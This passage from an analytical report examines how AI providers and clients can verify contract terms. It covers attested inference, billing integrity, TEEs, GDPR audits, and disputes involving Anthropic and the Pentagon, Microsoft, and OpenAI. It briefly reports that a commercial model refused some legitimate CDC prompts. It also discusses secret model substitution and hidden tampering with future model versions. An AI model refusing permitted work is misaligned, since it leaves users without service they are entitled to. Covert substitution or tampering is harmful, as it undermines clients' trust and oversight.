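| Restricting the model to approved clients | Currently deployable | Provider |
| Suspending a client's access | Currently deployable | Provider |
| Attesting that inference ran in a TEE | Near-term | Client |
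| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Requires research | Client |
| A zero-knowledge proof of each inference | Requires research | Client |

The last column, which is not part of Ansari's review, helps show that the mechanisms that would give a client like the clinic independent evidence are less mature than those that help the provider.

Attested inference was near-term because the hardware existed but none of the four companies offered the feature through its ordinary interface for running models. Ansari attributes its absence to the companies' product decisions, not to missing technology. OpenAI's pilot six months later supports that view, although a pilot with a few customers is far from general availability.

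Ansari also examined whom each mechanism would work against, considering four roles (the developer of a model, the deployer who runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it) at three levels of capability. Of these roles, the deployer most resembles a provider that hosts its own model. Ansari found only two mechanisms adequate against a deployer of medium capability: attested inference, and cryptographic signatures on a model's reasoning and its requests to other software.

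No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable deployer with the resources of a state. Seventeen were inadequate, and three (the same two and request rate limits) gave partial protection. Such a deployer could run the model on its own infrastructure, where a commercial platform's meters and filters would not apply. It might also compromise the keys used for the signatures and attestations. Most clinics deal with less powerful companies, but the finding would matter to a clinic whose provider might come under government pressure.

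These ratings depend heavily on judgment. The companies did not yet offer attested inference, so Ansari rated a future version of the product. Oddly, Ansari also rated attested inference as adequate against a deployer of medium capability but not against a weaker one.

A second person independently repeated seven of the twenty readiness ratings. The two raters agreed exactly on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when larger differences counted more and 0.53 when all differences counted equally. Seven ratings are too few for a precise estimate, as Ansari acknowledges. The second rater assessed only the mechanisms' readiness, so the finding about state-level deployers rests on one person's assessment.

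### Checking the bill

A clinic that buys 1,000 inferences on the provider's servers can keep its own count of requests. But providers price most language models by the token, and the customer doesn't always see all the tokens. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. According to Ansari, OpenAI shows customers a summary of this reasoning and reports the number of hidden tokens.

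Suppose the clinic receives a 300-token diagnosis and a bill for 4,300 tokens. It can count the 300, but only the provider knows whether the model produced another 4,000 hidden tokens. Providers also report how much of a request they handled with saved results from earlier work, and the clinic cannot check that either.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a November review of the security of hosted models, treat correct billing as part of what they call service integrity. Let M* be the model that the customer paid for and S the system that actually answers. For every request x in the customer's workload, service integrity requires that

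D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

The first condition limits the difference D between what the two would produce, including any hidden output, which rules out secretly replacing the model with a noticeably worse one. The second condition requires the charge c to equal the published price π for the request's actual usage τ. A provider could break only the first by billing honestly for a cheap substitute, or only the second by running the right model and overstating the usage.

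An attested meter could provide evidence for the second condition, as S-FaaS and AccTEE do for cloud programs, but the provider would have to install it. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 published defenses and found that customers acting alone cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. They also compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found none that covers service integrity from the customer's side.

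Researchers have paid this problem little attention. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, about 44% concern whether a model follows its rules of behavior, such as by refusing dangerous requests. Studies of service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together make up only 13.3%. Zhou and colleagues searched specifically for work on verifying token counts and auditing bills, so their search terms alone probably don't explain the low share. They also included only some of the many studies on behavior, so the true imbalance is probably greater.

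A second author independently classified 30 of the studies. Agreement was good, with kappa between 0.71 and 0.94 depending on the question. It was lowest on whether researchers had tested a defense against attackers who adapted to it.

Zhou and colleagues mention another arrangement, common in healthcare, finance and government, in which the model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits. The customer can then observe the model's use directly and has less need to trust the provider's bill, but the provider has to worry about what the customer does with the hardware.

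### Hardware in the client's hands

The 2021 study of Android apps by Sun and colleagues gives a figure of 41% for unprotected models. This must be a share of the apps that contained a model, not of all the apps studied, because the others had nothing to protect.

Businesses have since become more interested in protective hardware. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% of organizations were using confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. These figures do not show how many organizations had placed a model on a client's device or used TEEs to enforce a contract.

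Forough and colleagues compare six types of TEE, including Arm's TrustZone and CCA. They list side channels as an open problem, particularly for language models that produce their answers one token at a time. They also warn that protecting one component does not protect the rest of the system. For example, a TEE around a model does not automatically cover the storage and other software the model uses.

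Most of the prototypes exclude such problems. GuaranTEE's threat model excludes side channels, VECODI's excludes tampering with the chip, and chip makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. Each exclusion is reasonable in an experiment on something else, such as speed or the correctness of a counter, but together they leave out much of what a dishonest client could try.

Locks and guards can keep most people away from the machines in a data center, though not the company that owns them. When the model runs on a client's device, the client has the most reason to get around the quota and also has private access to the hardware for as long as the agreement lasts. A small clinic would probably find it cheaper to buy another 1,000 inferences than to hire someone to attack the chip, but an attack may be worth the cost to a competitor that signs up as a client to obtain a model worth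 millions of dollars. The provider therefore has to consider what its model is worth and who the client is, as well as how well the chip resists attack.

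## Disputes over usage terms without technical proof

Most clients of AI companies still depend on contracts and data-protection law rather than on technical proof.

### What the law and the contract let a client check

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data such as X-rays. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the provider hosts the model, the clinic would normally be the controller and the provider its processor. If the model runs in the clinic and no data leaves the building, the provider may be neither.

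Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5, an organization must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in ways incompatible with them. This is looser than "only for diagnosis" because it allows a second purpose compatible with the first. Article 6 lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the two purposes, the nature of the data and the possible consequences for the patients. A regulator asks whether the new purpose is close enough to the old one, while Tschantz and colleagues asked whether an action belonged to the best plan for a purpose, but both tests require knowing what the provider is actually doing.

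Article 5 also requires the controller to demonstrate its own compliance. The clinic is therefore accountable for its patients' data, but the article gives it no way to inspect the provider's systems.

Article 28 is more useful to the clinic. It requires a contract under which the provider processes the X-rays only on the clinic's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires something else. When the service ends, the provider must delete or return the X-rays, as the clinic chooses. If the provider decides to use the X-rays for its own purposes, such as training its next model, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

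The provider must also give the clinic the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections". The clinic can do the audit itself or appoint an auditor. An auditor could read the provider's procedures, question its engineers, and check who has opened the stored X-rays and how long the system keeps them. But the auditor sees only the systems the provider presents during the visit, and could easily miss a copy stored elsewhere.

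Few small clinics would pay for such an audit, and contracts often limit the right to request one. Many cloud companies respond to audit requests with a report from an auditor they hired themselves, and allow an inspection only if the report leaves a question unanswered.

In contracts for hosted models, the provider usually promises not to train on a business customer's data without permission and to delete requests and answers after a fixed period, often 30 days. These contracts usually make exceptions for suspected misuse and legal obligations. The clinic can check that it has chosen the right settings and that old requests have disappeared from its account, but it cannot check that the provider has erased them. Outsiders cannot verify deletion even in Google's attested analytics system.

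The provider has the same difficulty when its terms restrict what the client may do with the model. The three prominent disputes described below involved terms that one side could not check. They don't show how often providers or clients break their agreements, because the press and the courts mostly deal with large or political cases, and undiscovered breaches never reach them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

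US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The usage policy for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was more permissive than the commercial one, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic could not tell whether the department was complying, because only the department and its contractors could have seen a breach. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The department's version of Claude included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

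In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

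The department held that a supplier should not have a say in lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a December meeting that the department call them in real time to request an exception. Michael regarded this as a demand for a role in approving operations. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over the department.

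The two sides also disagreed about an incident during a military operation. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude, raising doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Media reports in the court record linked the incident to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the later appeals ruling. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use. Michael wrote that the existing terms clearly permitted it, so neither side alleged a breach.

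Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal decision followed on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

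The department relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert the system | The same kinds of sabotage, or extract data from a product or otherwise manipulate it |
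| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

Early rulings also favored different sides. The California court suspended the government's measures on March 26, but on April 8 the appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the second law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case, quotes the appeals court as weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a conflict.

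In the California case, the department's account of the risk changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the department did not rebut this evidence. Anthropic can only supply a new version, which the department and cloud companies test before approving. The department then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

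Judge Lin found no reasonable basis for suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. She wrote that many technology suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, and that an open disagreement about contract terms is not sabotage. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

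Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer had filed a brief supporting the department in the appeals case.

According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued at the hearing in that case that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. The majority was not persuaded. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The California order describes one such incident in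 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. As Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic pointed out that it could not turn Claude off remotely. The court replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

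Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberately deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the department's terms or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, likewise argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors.

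The two courts interpreted different definitions, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower one. But they disagreed about the government's motive. The California court found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the appeals court attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

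On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request. The court appears not to have decided by early December, so the designation under the second law remains in force.

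The department objected to the limits themselves, so better evidence of compliance would not have settled this dispute. In principle, a jointly signed monitoring plan like Rinberg's could have let Anthropic check whether anyone was using Claude for mass surveillance without seeing the department's prompts. But the department would have had to agree to the monitoring, which seems unlikely given that it would not accept the prohibition.

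Attestation could have helped with one of the department's worries, that Anthropic might secretly replace the version of Claude the department had tested. A measurement that covered the model's weights could confirm that the tested version was the one running. It would not show how that version would respond to a request the testers had not tried. The department would also have to repeat the tests for each new version, and the appeals court located the risk in new versions.

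The appeals ruling also suggests that a client may object to enforcement itself. The majority treated Anthropic's ability to restrict what its model does as a security risk, even though Anthropic was open about the restrictions. The ruling concerns federal procurement and does not govern private contracts, but other clients may have similar worries. A hospital might not want its diagnostic model to stop at the 1,000th inference during an emergency. It would probably find a fixed limit, such as VECODI's count, easier to plan for than a lease the owner can revoke at any time, as in AegisProto. Refusals trained into a model by its provider are even harder to plan for, because the client may not discover them until it makes the request.

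### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft acted on evidence of a breach in 2025, whereas Anthropic never accused the Pentagon of breaking its terms. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

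The unit knew what it was storing, but Microsoft had promised its customers not to look at their content. In May, Microsoft said an earlier review had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken the terms. After The Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review with an outside law firm. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages, but did not read the stored data.

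On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith said that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

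The records of storage and AI use helped to confirm the report, and a mutually trusted meter like the one in S-FaaS would make such records harder to dispute. But the amount of storage does not show what a customer is storing or why. A TEE that hid the data from Microsoft would have protected the unit's privacy but made the terms of service harder to enforce, because it would have hidden the recordings as well as it would hide a clinic's X-rays. A monitoring plan could in principle search the data for forbidden uses inside the TEE, but only if the customer had accepted it beforehand and could not keep its recordings outside the monitored system.

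### OpenAI and the order to keep conversations

OpenAI had told ChatGPT users that it would normally erase a conversation within 30 days after they deleted it. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing the company for copyright infringement, argued that deleted conversations might contain evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output data that it would otherwise have deleted.

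Users could not tell from their accounts that OpenAI was now keeping deleted conversations. They could learn this because the order was public and OpenAI announced that it was contesting the order. OpenAI argued that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but it had to comply while it appealed. Its obligation to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025.

Retention promises usually make an exception for legal obligations, so this was not a simple breach of contract. But the exception in Article 28 of the GDPR covers only EU and member state law, so an American order could leave a provider unable to comply with both legal systems.

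The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or business customers who used OpenAI's API with zero data retention. OpenAI had no stored conversations to preserve for the zero-retention customers. If a clinic stored encrypted records with the provider and held the only keys, a court could order the provider to keep the records but would have to get the keys from the clinic to read them.

A key service like the one in Google's analytics system would offer less protection. A court could order the operator to change the software to keep old keys instead of erasing them, although anyone who checked the public log would see the change. The operator might also be able to keep old keys without changing the software, by stopping the service's clock.
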